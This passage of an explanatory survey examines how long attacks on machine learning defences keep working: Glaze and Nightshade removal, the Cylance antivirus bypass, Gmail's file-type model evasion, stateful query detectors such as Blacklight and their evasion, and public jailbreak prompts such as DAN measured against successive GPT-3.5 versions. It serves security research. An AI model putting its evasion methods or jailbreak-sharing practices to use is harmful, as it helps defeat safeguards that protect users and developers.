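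The judges were paid online workers rather than artists, who might have noticed more. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of these tools. The researchers argue that ordinary people's judgement still matters because they may buy the art.

### The tool makers' replies

The Glaze team had already responded to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They reported that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who weren't famous enough to be in the generator's original training data, and they criticized how its developers had evaluated it. Hönig and colleagues included contemporary artists and human judges partly to address these objections.

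This time the Glaze team released a new version of the tool, 2.1, and Hönig and colleagues accept that it protects against the specific attacks in their paper. In a note on the paper, the Glaze team acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better images than the version the team had first tested. The team also said that 2.1 was stronger than earlier releases and that the attack's effect varied a lot between artists and styles.

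This is an improvement for pictures protected with version 2.1, but it doesn't help artists who relied on earlier versions. In a small test on one artist's work, Hönig and colleagues still got almost perfect mimicry even against version 2.0, which came out after the main study.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more general removal method, similar to what the adaptive trainer did in the face experiments. The researchers ran the public tools on clean pictures to make protected copies, then trained a network to recognize what the tools had added so that they could subtract it. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It also worked on Glaze, and one trained network could recognize the output of several tools.

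*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to how regular the alterations are, and explores less predictable ones. These might defeat LightShed until somebody retrained it. They may do less against the method in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), which uses general-purpose image models to remove protection and doesn't need examples of what the tools add. Such models will probably keep improving whether or not anyone is trying to defeat Glaze, so someone who wants to train on protected art may only have to wait for better ones, as with face recognition.

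### Whether temporary protection is worth having

Fawkes had been downloaded 840,000 times by May 2022, according to BGR, and Glaze and Nightshade together have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project page. Fawkes was still available in early 2026, although BGR says it's unclear whether it works against current AI products. The Glaze home page now offers version 2.2, advertised as supporting newer graphics cards.

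The Glaze team says on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could leave protected art vulnerable. It cites Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on this point.

It argues that the tool is a necessary first step. Temporary protection, or protection that only makes copying more expensive, could still be worth having, depending on who the user is trying to stop and for how long.

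The case for altering photos to defeat face recognition is weak. The trainer keeps the photos, and if it has also kept camera footage, it can search that footage again with a better model. Someone who was unrecognizable at a demonstration in March could be identified from the same footage in December. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry about people who post photos only because the tool exists, and who end up with less privacy than if it didn't. Someone who would have posted the photos anyway loses much less, though a detector could reveal that they had tried to hide, which might attract police attention.

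Artists have a better case for altering their pictures than people avoiding face recognition do, because many of the companies that collect pictures aren't after any particular artist. A company with billions of pictures might use a detector like LightShed's to discard the protected ones, since that is simpler than repairing them. This would keep those pictures out of its training data, as the artist wanted. But a face recognition company that discards altered photos can still recognize the user from a single unaltered one.

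A forger who wants one artist's style won't discard the altered pictures, and the extra work of cleaning them seems small. Hönig and colleagues needed only ordinary software, and a network like LightShed's can clean any number of pictures once trained. More downloads also make such a network more worth building. Eighteen pictures per artist were enough for Hönig and colleagues, and an established artist probably already has more than that online without protection, so a newcomer who protects everything from the start has more to gain.

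On the LightShed page, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the tool's developers, calls the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses." Regular updates to the defenses could well protect an artist's newest pictures some of the time, though they can't restore protection to older ones. That may be enough if most of the income from a picture comes early.

Other measures avoid this problem by preventing the trainer from getting a usable copy. *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) reports that ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists, is opting its users out of AI training by default and blocking the programs that collect pictures. ArtStation concedes that this only makes collection harder, but it can improve the block later to protect pictures that nobody has copied yet. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues prefer laws that restrict face recognition. A law that made companies delete the photos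 they had collected would remove the trainer's main advantage, because a retroactive defence requires the old photos.

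## Malware filters and intrusion detectors that are updated

Attackers who send out malware, which is software written to steal data or damage a computer, can send a different file tomorrow, unlike someone who has already posted an altered photo. The companies that filter malware also change their products, some every few months and some every day. An attack on a filter works until one of these changes happens to break it or the company learns of the attack and fixes the weakness.

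### Where the detector sits

Malware filters examine files, and network intrusion detectors examine traffic for signs of a break-in. Many of both now use machine learning, but the learned model is rarely the only defence. A company may first compare each file with signatures, which are stored patterns from known malware. It may run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the file can do no harm, and watch what it does. Analysts may then review files the automatic stages flag. The model is mainly used to catch new malware, which has no signature yet.

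If each of these stages can block a file by itself, the attacker has to beat all of them. But if the model can override the other stages, or determines which of them examine the file, fooling the model may be enough to get the file through. Both arrangements have failed in commercial products.

### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus program that relied mainly on a neural network, which scored each file from -1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber announced that they could make the network give good scores to almost any malware. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that one simple modification, which left the malicious code unchanged, worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019.

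The researchers then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. About 84% got past the network, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). WannaCry, which had crippled hospitals two years earlier, saw its score rise from -1,000 to 545. A stronger version of the modification got 340 of the 384 files (88.54%) through.

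*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) reports that the attack succeeded only 50% of the time in the vendor's own tests. The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, thought the difference mattered little because attackers could easily find a version that worked either way. Even at 50%, an attacker with five different malware programs would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if each program's chance were independent of the others.

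Skylight Cyber called its method a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed the word, saying that the method got past only one of CylancePROTECT's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The product also had defences for memory, scripts and attached devices. But Skylight's researchers had run modified malware on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, and none of the other defences stopped it, so the attacker did not have to beat each layer. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product did use signatures and hand-written rules, but that the AI took precedence.

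All of this concerns only Cylance's product. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that Symantec and Trend Micro didn't rely on AI enough to be at risk. He suspected that two other vendors might be vulnerable to the same kind of analysis, though probably not to the exact same method. He hadn't tested any of the four, so it is unknown whether the attack works on products other than Cylance's.

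### Three days on one edition, seven weeks on another

Skylight spent about a week on the analysis, the bypass and the write-up. Its researchers published on 18 July without warning the vendor, because they didn't regard the bypass as a software vulnerability. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance announced it had fixed the scoring it ran on its own servers and would send a new version to customers' computers over the next few days. It had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

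Ashkenazy had expected a proper repair to take longer. The bias he had exploited seemed to be there to stop the product from raising false alarms about legitimate programs, and he doubted that the company could retrain it away without bringing the false alarms back. Permeh had correctly predicted that the repair wouldn't take long, but it is harder to tell how thorough it was.

The CERT Coordination Center thought the patch should stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred the latter from the failures of neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and reported no tests of its own.

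The vendor then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to test the updated product. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) says that SE Labs altered samples of common malware using Skylight's technique and some others, and that the product caught every variation. This is the best evidence that the repair worked, but it is the vendor's own summary and doesn't say how many files were tested. If an attack still worked on 5% of files, a test of 20 random files would miss it about 36% of the time.

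On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. The vendor had told the researchers that the enterprise edition was fixed, but they couldn't verify this. If both are right, the attack worked for between three days and perhaps a week against companies, and for at least 51 days against home users.

These figures start from the day of publication. Before then, the vendor had no particular reason to change the features involved. Permeh said that Cylance retrained its models about every six months, and that customers needed the new version only if they wanted the latest features. A criminal who had found the same weakness and told no one might therefore have been able to use it for months. Even the next retraining might not have removed the weakness if the company had kept training the model to be lenient towards the same legitimate programs.

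### The file-type model in Gmail

Gmail can't run its most advanced scanners on every attachment, because they are slow and expensive. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, describe a pipeline with three stages:

1. A fast scan looks for signatures of known malware.
2. If it finds nothing, one or more programs work out what type of file it is.
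3. A scanner built for that type of file, such as PDFs, examines it in more depth.

Magika, one of the programs in the middle stage, is a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the start, middle and end of a file. It helped Google identify file types more accurately than its older rules did, so Google could send 11% more files to specialized scanners. However, Magika's developers had not designed it to resist attack. If an attacker can get Magika to mistake a PDF for something else, the file goes to a scanner that doesn't check for PDF malware, and the attacker avoids the much harder job of fooling the PDF scanner.

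Google had also released Magika publicly. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, found that Gmail ran the same model with the same parameters. An outsider could therefore carry out a white-box attack on one part of Gmail without breaking into any system.

The researchers tested this on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognized. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files if they didn't have to keep working afterward. The researchers then tried seven common formats and required the changed files to still work. Changing thirteen bytes gave 90% success in every format, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the success rate reached 100%.

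These percentages are for Magika alone. For Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues report a single demonstration, in which one malicious PDF reached a second account they controlled. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that signatures wouldn't stop it. They also had to get round Gmail's file-name rules, which block some attachments outright and send others to the right scanner regardless of Magika's output. Getting round those rules meant that some recipients' computers might be unable to open the resulting file.

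A short calculation shows how far the two success rates can differ. Take a file that has already got past the signatures. Let m be the chance that the pipeline sends it to the wrong scanner, w the chance that the wrong scanner misses it, and r the chance that the right scanner misses it. Then:

P(file gets through) = m × w + (1 − m) × r

Suppose that the right scanner misses 5% of such files and the wrong one misses 90%. These numbers are invented, as the study doesn't give the real ones. With no attack and perfect routing, 5% of the files get through. If the attack misroutes 90% of them, 81.5% get through. But if the wrong scanner misses only half of the files it receives, 45.5% get through, even though the attack on Magika misroutes just as many files.

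### Making the model harder to copy

Google could have replaced the public model in Gmail with a private one. The easiest way is to retrain the same design from a different random starting point. Nasr and colleagues found that when an attack built on one such model changed ten bytes, it worked on a second model 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who has the exact model.

That is a much larger benefit than Wu and colleagues found when they retrained an object detector, since their printed pattern still worked on it. The difference may be because the pattern was a large, bold image, while the changes to the files were a few bytes chosen to suit one set of parameters, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

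The benefit also disappeared when the attacker trained several copies of his own and built the attack against all of them at once, as LowKey does with its four extractors. As the number of copies grew, the success rate approached that of an attack on the exact model. The researchers also tried changing the network's design and hiding which bytes of the file it reads. Both made the attack harder, but attackers who trained enough copies could still succeed. When the choice of bytes was hidden, training up to 4,096 copies brought the success rate back above 90%.

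Another option was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered files correctly. Training against ten changed bytes lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against fifteen lowered it below 90%. Even a two-point loss is serious for a service that scans billions of emails. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model had been trained against still succeeded nearly every time.

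The defence Google adopted uses one step of the AES encryption standard to scramble a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. The model learns to classify files in this scrambled form. An attacker who doesn't know the key can train any number of copies with other keys, but these turn out to be poor substitutes for the real model.

| What the attacker faces and has | Bytes changed | Misclassified |
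|---|---|---|
| The exact model, file may break | 5 | 90% |
| The exact model, file must still work (seven formats) | 13 | 90% |
| A retrained model, one copy to practise on | 10 | 35% |
| The scrambled model, 512 copies to practise on | 50 | 20% |

The number of bytes changed isn't a very good measure of the attacker's effort, because nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment and most common formats leave room to change more than a thousand of them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that random changes to many bytes also cause the scrambled model to make mistakes. The 512 copies are a better measure of effort, because training them takes computing power and a large collection of files (the researchers gathered 20 million for their own copies). An attacker with those resources may well have an easier way to deliver malware.

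Google has since put the scrambled model into Gmail, where it adds less than a microsecond per file. The researchers say none of the attacks they describe still works there, but they don't claim the fix is permanent. Someone who obtained the key, or who could send Gmail a very large number of test files, might still succeed.

The study gives no dates for the discovery or the repair, so we can't tell how long the attack worked. Google ended it by changing the model in response to the researchers' report, just as Cylance changed its product in response to a weakness that Skylight had published. Neither case shows how an ordinary update would have affected an attack the company didn't know about.

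### Retraining every day

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested ordinary updates directly. They wanted to know whether an attack on an intrusion detector would survive if the owner simply kept retraining it on new traffic, with no thought of defending against that attack.

ElShehaby and Matrawy built three detectors: a plain neural network, a convolutional network, and a support vector machine that separated harmless from malicious traffic with a flat boundary. The data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of network traffic recorded over a series of days. On each of three consecutive days, they added the new traffic to everything from earlier days, drew a random sample from the whole pool, and retrained the detectors on that sample. None of the training data contained examples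 of the attacks on the detectors.

The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the detector as it was on the first day and used one of three standard methods to build an attack on it. The researchers then tried the same attack on the detector as it was that day, one day later and two days later. They chose these delays because attacks on network traffic are complicated, and they assumed an attacker would need at least a day or two to prepare one.

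After one retraining, the accuracy of every detector was back above 90%. The support vector machine had fallen from 99.8% to 15% and returned to 99.8%. But accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed attacks, and the researchers had altered the harmless traffic in their test data along with the malicious traffic. An intruder cares mainly about how much malicious traffic the detector misses. For PGD, one of the stronger methods, their detailed results give these shares:

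| Detector | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0% | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The attack on the support vector machine succeeded completely at first but failed completely within a day. The convolutional network never missed much malicious traffic, because the attack mostly made it raise false alarms. The plain neural network still missed about a tenth of the malicious traffic after one retraining, and slightly more after two. At that miss rate, an intruder who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one past the detector, though the other attempts might give him away.

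elShehaby and Matrawy explain the recovery by the way these attacks work. The attacker makes a small change that pushes a piece of traffic just across the detector's boundary between malicious and harmless. When the detector is retrained, the boundary shifts, and the old change may no longer carry the traffic across it. They also note that this can go the other way. Other researchers have found that an update sometimes makes a model vulnerable to inputs that it used to classify correctly.

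The experiment lasted only three days, and other researchers have found errors in how the dataset's creators labelled the traffic. The attacks also changed the numbers fed into the detector rather than the traffic itself, and an outsider normally can't reach those numbers. elShehaby and Matrawy chose this kind of attack on purpose, arguing that if the simplest kind of retraining weakens an attacker with these advantages, it should also hinder more realistic attackers.

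That argument doesn't cover an attack built to fool several versions of the detector at once, which a realistic attacker might use and which might well survive the next day's retraining. elShehaby and Matrawy tested only an attacker who aimed at a single version. In the Gmail study, that kind of attacker lost the most when the target was a retrained model, but recovered much of the loss by training more copies. elShehaby and Matrawy also didn't retrain a detector on the same old data for comparison, so it isn't clear whether the newer traffic or the extra training made the difference.

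Building several versions is harder against an intrusion detector than against Magika, because nobody publishes the detector and an outsider usually can't see its alerts. One published attack avoids this problem by training a substitute detector, but elShehaby and Matrawy point out that it assumes the attacker has half of the target's training data. An intruder could also change his traffic at random. This requires no knowledge of the detector, so retraining would probably make little difference. But random changes work unreliably, and some make the traffic easier to detect.

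### Detectors left alone

Companies usually retrain their detectors to keep up with concept drift, not to break attacks. Concept drift happens when the things a model has to recognize change after its training. Ordinary traffic changes as people use new programs, and malicious traffic changes as intruders alter their techniques. A detector that nobody updates will therefore tend to miss more over time, even if no attacker has studied it.

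How quickly malware detection models age is disputed, and Cylance advertised that its own aged slowly. Asia Pacific Security Magazine's *SE Labs test shows CylancePROTECT identifies and blocks threats* repeats the company's claim that a model could be up to 33 months ahead of new malware without updates. Vice reports that Cylance commissioned the test, and that software from 2015 recognized malware that first appeared in 2016 and 2018. The 33-month figure is the best result, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a typical new threat.

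Even so, the bypass doesn't contradict the claim. The malware writers whose work appeared in the SE Labs test presumably hadn't designed it around Cylance's 2015 model, so it may have closely resembled what the model had already seen. Skylight's researchers, by contrast, bought a copy of the product and looked for its mistakes. Even if a model has worked for years against malware that wasn't designed to evade it, someone who studies it can still defeat it within a week, and infrequent updates give that person plenty of time.

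elShehaby and Matrawy didn't keep an unretrained copy of their detectors, so their experiment can't show how fast one would have decayed. They did take precautions against a danger on the other side. A model that learns only from the latest data can lose the ability to recognize older attacks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and an intruder could then succeed with something that had stopped working months before. This is why they drew each day's sample from all the earlier days as well.

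### Poisoning through retraining

A detector that learns from new traffic every day also learns from intruders' traffic. This is a serious objection to relying on retraining, because an intruder could try to train the detector to classify their traffic as normal.

elShehaby and Matrawy mention a 2020 attack of this kind on a detector for internet-connected devices. The attackers planted a backdoor, so that the detector classed certain malicious traffic as harmless. But this detector used federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send in the results. That gives an attacker who controls some of the participants a direct way to influence the model. If one company collects the traffic and trains the model itself, the attacker has to get malicious examples into its collection with the wrong label.

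The effect of retraining on an attack depends on where the labels come from. If the company uses the detector's own classifications as labels, any attack that gets through enters the next day's training data as harmless traffic, and retraining makes the detector more likely to accept it. If analysts or a slower sandbox check the traffic before training, the same attack enters the data as malicious, and retraining makes it less likely to work again. In the Carleton University experiment by elShehaby and Matrawy, the labels came with the dataset and nobody tampered with them, so the measured recovery assumes that the defender can label traffic correctly.

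Keeping old data dilutes traffic that an intruder planted on a single day, but it also keeps that traffic in the pool until someone finds it. If every day contributes the same amount, one day's planted traffic makes up at most a thirtieth of the pool after a month. An intruder who can plant a little every day avoids this dilution, since 1% of each day's traffic is also 1% of the pool.

Poisoning is slower and less certain than evasion for most intruders, so frequent retraining probably does more good than harm for a company that checks its labels. The company can also test each new version on a fixed set of trusted files or traffic, and keep the old version if the new one does worse. This won't reveal a backdoor that affects only traffic missing from the test set. Testing also delays the update, which gives an attack on the current version longer to work.

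## Defences that change from one query to the next

A company that retrains its detector every night still runs the same model all day, so someone who finds a mistake in the morning can exploit it until the evening. Many companies leave a model unchanged for months. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) suggested building models that change every time they run.

Goodfellow's argument starts from the fact that researchers test models on examples drawn at random, each independent of the others. An attacker instead chooses each input after seeing what happened to the last, and can resend one that worked. Goodfellow called any fixed model a "sitting duck" once the attacker has found a weak point.

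### One mistake, repeated

Goodfellow's example is an attack that Gilmer and colleagues had described a year earlier. The attacker sends ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, then sends that picture over and over.

Take a model that gets 2% of pictures wrong on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories. The attacker finds a mistake after 50 tries on average. If he can send 10,000 pictures in all, the remaining 9,950 are all mistakes, and the error rate goes from 2% to about 99.5%. For a model with an ordinary error rate r and an attacker who sends m pictures:

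error rate under attack = (m − 1/r) / m

Better accuracy helps little. To hold the error rate under this attack to 5%, the model could misclassify only about one in 10,000 ordinary pictures, and Goodfellow doubts that this is possible for many tasks. Even then, the error rate would climb towards 100% if the company kept the model long enough. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because it generally doesn't make a model more accurate on ordinary pictures. The attack is weaker if the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, which might take roughly ten times as many tries when there are ten categories.

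Goodfellow's defence against this attack is a model that stores every input and gives no answer when one is repeated. An attacker can then exploit each mistake only once, which brings the error rate back to 2% or less. Goodfellow didn't intend anyone to use this in practice. A spam filter with this rule would not classify the second copy of a legitimate email sent to two people. An attacker with his own copy of the model could also collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and use each once. Goodfellow hoped later designs would change unpredictably enough for such a copy to go out of date quickly.

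### Retrying against a randomized model

An easy way to make a model vary between queries is to add different random noise to each picture before classifying it. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Keane Lucas and colleagues argue that this can make the model less secure, because an attacker can send the same input again. They call this weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

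If a randomized classifier draws fresh noise for every query and classifies an input correctly with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.9, it is right twenty times in a row with probability 12%, so an attacker who submits the input twenty times has an 88% chance of at least one success. If the defender instead chooses the noise once and reuses it for every query, the model gives the same answer to that input every time, so retrying it doesn't help.

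Lucas and colleagues compared randomized and fixed-noise versions of randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture through the underlying classifier and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the number of tries rose, the accuracy of the randomized version fell below that of the fixed-noise version, even with votes of 100 copies, the size that the defence's inventors used.

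Larger votes do reduce the problem, because they make the answer more predictable. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the classifier gets 60% of a picture's noisy copies right. If it used one copy per query, it would almost certainly give a wrong answer at least once in twenty tries. With 100 copies per vote, each vote would be right about 97% of the time, and the attacker's chance of getting a wrong answer in twenty tries would fall to a little over 40%.

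Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who knows the model's parameters and designs an input to fool it. They took three published defences, made a fixed-noise version of each, and attacked both versions. Randomized smoothing did equally well with fixed and random noise once each vote used about five copies of the input. The two versions of a second defence performed nearly identically.

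The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to clean it, which should also remove the attacker's changes. The original version classified 88% of pictures correctly under attack. Accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when the defence alternated between two, and with three it matched the original. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning. That seems right, but some variation clearly helped, since using one fixed pattern raised the error rate from 12% to 33%.

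Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness helps against attackers who see only the model's answers, and that randomized smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee if an attacker knows the noise in advance. Their other objection is that randomness makes a defence hard to evaluate. One earlier defence made random changes to each picture, and its developers credited its strength to those changes. Other researchers then defeated it by including the same kinds of change in their attack.

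### One success or many

Goodfellow's advice seems to conflict with that of Lucas and colleagues because they have different attackers in mind. Suppose noise has a 10% chance of making a model misjudge any given input from an attacker. The defender can draw fresh noise for every query or draw it once and keep it. An attacker who sends one input twenty times will average two successes either way. With fresh noise, he will probably get at least one, whereas with fixed noise he has a 10% chance that all twenty succeed and a 90% chance that none do.

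Fixed noise is a much weaker defence if the attacker can switch to other inputs. He needs to try about ten to find one that works, and that one then works every time.

| Attacker's position | Fresh noise for each query | One fixed noise pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One input, 20 tries: chance of at least one success | 88% | 10% |
| One input, 20 tries: average number of successes | 2 | 2 |
| Many inputs, 1,000 tries: average number of successes | 100 | about 990 |

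An attacker who needs to get one malicious file past a filter would therefore rather face a randomized model than a fixed one, while a spammer who wants to send the same picture a million times would prefer the fixed model.

In practice, some inputs fool a randomized model more often than others, and the attacker can search for the ones that fool it most often. Goodfellow points out that if the model's most likely answer to even one input is wrong, the attacker can repeat that input and succeed at least half the time, so he didn't think randomness with fixed odds was enough.

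Adding memory to a randomized model prevents an attacker from retrying the same input, since the model can reject any input it has already processed. But the attacker can change a single pixel and try again, so the defender has to detect near-copies too.

### Recognizing similar queries

Near-copies can also reveal a more skilled attacker. An attacker who sees only a model's answers often has to find a working input by trial and error, changing a picture slightly each time and using the answer to choose the next change. This can take thousands of queries, most of them very similar. Stateful detection records past queries and looks for this pattern.

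*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Chicago group that also made Fawkes, described a version fast enough for a large service. It turns each picture into a set of short codes, designed so that similar pictures share most of their codes, and rejects a query that shares too many codes with an earlier query from any account. An earlier detector kept a separate record for each account, so an attacker could get round it by opening more accounts.

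In tests by Li and colleagues, Blacklight detected most kinds of attack within two to six queries, and attackers who carried on after detection never succeeded. The defender can't store every query for ever, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing the record every day or two. An attacker could make a little progress after each clearing, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Blacklight's developers estimated even the fastest attack would take about three years this way.

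Feng and colleagues found a much faster way to evade this kind of defence. The defence rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones, so an attacker can use rejections to learn how different his queries need to be. Their method, OARS, adds this step to existing attacks. The standard versions of six attacks never succeeded against Blacklight. With OARS, the best of them succeeded on 99% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and on 100% in two tests with larger pictures, but the weakest succeeded only 38% of the time in one of those tests.

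With a stricter Blacklight setting, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures. On a site that receives a million ordinary pictures a day, that would mean 9,000 false alarms instead of 2,000. Running Blacklight together with a second detector didn't stop OARS either.

A defender could hide the rejections by giving random answers instead. Goodfellow had suggested this for cases where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker who would accept any wrong answer could get one by sending the same unaltered picture twice, without attacking the model.

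### The price of a flagged query

Feng and colleagues estimate that beating these detectors costs an attacker an extra $18 or so per picture at most, and less than $1 at the low end, based on what commercial services charge for queries. Their estimate assumes that a rejected query costs no more than any other.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the number of queries is a poor measure of cost when the target is a filter for harmful content. A social network doesn't mind if someone uploads a thousand holiday photos, but a few pornographic ones can get the account suspended. They therefore count flagged queries, the ones that the filter labels as bad, separately:

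cost = (all queries × cost per query) + (flagged queries × extra cost per flag)

Earlier attacks do badly on this measure. In tests on an ordinary image classifier, 50% to 84% of their queries would have counted as flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries with an idea from an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Suppose the boundary between allowed and blocked pictures lies along a line of 1,000 steps. Repeatedly halving the range finds it in about ten queries, and the filter flags about five of them. Moving one step at a time from the allowed side can take up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. An attacker who can accept two flags needs at most about 63 queries, by taking large steps until the first flag and small ones afterwards.

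Their attacks needed between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, one of them needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, but its total queries rose from 225 to 311. By the formula above, that trade is worthwhile if a flag costs the attacker at least about as much as one extra query.

Meta's published rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations. Under similar rules, the attacker would need about 12 accounts per picture instead of 25. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's policies that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Even then, some of their other attacks might not be worthwhile, because they needed at least 350 times as many queries in total as the originals.

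These attacks also send many nearly identical pictures, which Blacklight looks for, but Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test them against such a detector. OARS makes its queries less similar, but Feng and colleagues didn't count how many a content filter would flag. A defender who rejected similar queries and also suspended accounts for flagged queries might be considerably harder to beat than either study suggests.

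### Newer detectors

OARS relies on seeing rejections, but hiding them isn't a complete defence. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used self-adaptive attacks to bypass Blacklight without seeing any rejections. They also built a new detector that withstood OARS. They conclude that a system needs active defences such as Blacklight as well as a more robust model, but that adaptive attackers will get past those defences unless the defences adapt too. Goodfellow's argument about fixed models therefore seems to apply to fixed detectors too.

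Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found another way to evade Blacklight. Blacklight saves time by using a shortcut to judge whether pictures are similar, and they made similar pictures that the shortcut treated as different. Their attack needed far fewer test queries than OARS. Their own detector adds randomness to the comparison and keeps it secret from the attacker. The randomness probably helps the defender, because an attacker who needs thousands of useful answers gains little from getting one query past the detector.

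The new detector also checks how the model's confidence scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to the model's last answer, which leaves a pattern in the scores. Frames from a surveillance camera look alike and can set off a similarity detector, but they aren't chosen this way and so lack the pattern. Lee and colleagues report that their detector caught up to 100% of attacks with false alarms of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for other leading detectors. They also report that it resists OARS.

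The 6% is a share of query sequences, so it isn't comparable with Blacklight's 0.2% of individual pictures, but it could still be a lot for a busy service. Blacklight also had a perfect record against persistent attackers in its developers' tests, and OARS appeared less than three years later. The new results will be more convincing if the detector still works against attacks designed to beat it.

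All these detectors work by catching the attacker while he is still searching. If he builds his input on a surrogate, the defender may see only one query and have nothing to compare it with. Debenedetti and colleagues call such transfer attacks "perfectly stealthy", though they succeed less often. Blacklight might detect the finished picture if several people uploaded it on the same day. It wouldn't detect the picture after clearing its record, and the picture would still work if the model hadn't changed by then.

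## Public jailbreak prompts tried on newer models

Most jailbreak prompts are ordinary text that people write by hand and share. The first ones for ChatGPT appeared online within weeks of its release in November 2022. Posting a prompt lets thousands of people use it, but it also lets the developer find it and train the next model to refuse it. Researchers can then test the same prompt on successive models to see when it stops working.

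For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The collection runs from December 2022 to December 2023. The title comes from the best-known prompt, DAN, which tells the chatbot to play a character with no rules.

Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 79% shared jailbreaks only once, but 28 continued for more than 100 days. One Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

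Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording. People shared the prompts in a typical small group for about 42 days, and those in a typical large group for 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary prompts that work and soon drop the others.

New prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Nobody measured whether keeping them private made them work for longer.

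### Online for 240 days

In this study, Shen and colleagues wrote that a highly effective jailbreak prompt had "persisted online" for more than 240 days. People often repeat this figure as how long the jailbreak lasted, but the researchers dated prompts by when people posted them and didn't try the prompt every week to see if it still worked.

The prompt had a 95% success rate on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in tests on the March 2023 versions of those models. A prompt can stay on a website long after it has stopped working on the newest model.

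The same study does contain a better measurement of how long the prompts worked. OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 available to developers, and Shen and colleagues tried the same prompts on three of them. They used 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade, and 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups:

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Question alone | With a jailbreak, average | With the best jailbreak |
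|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

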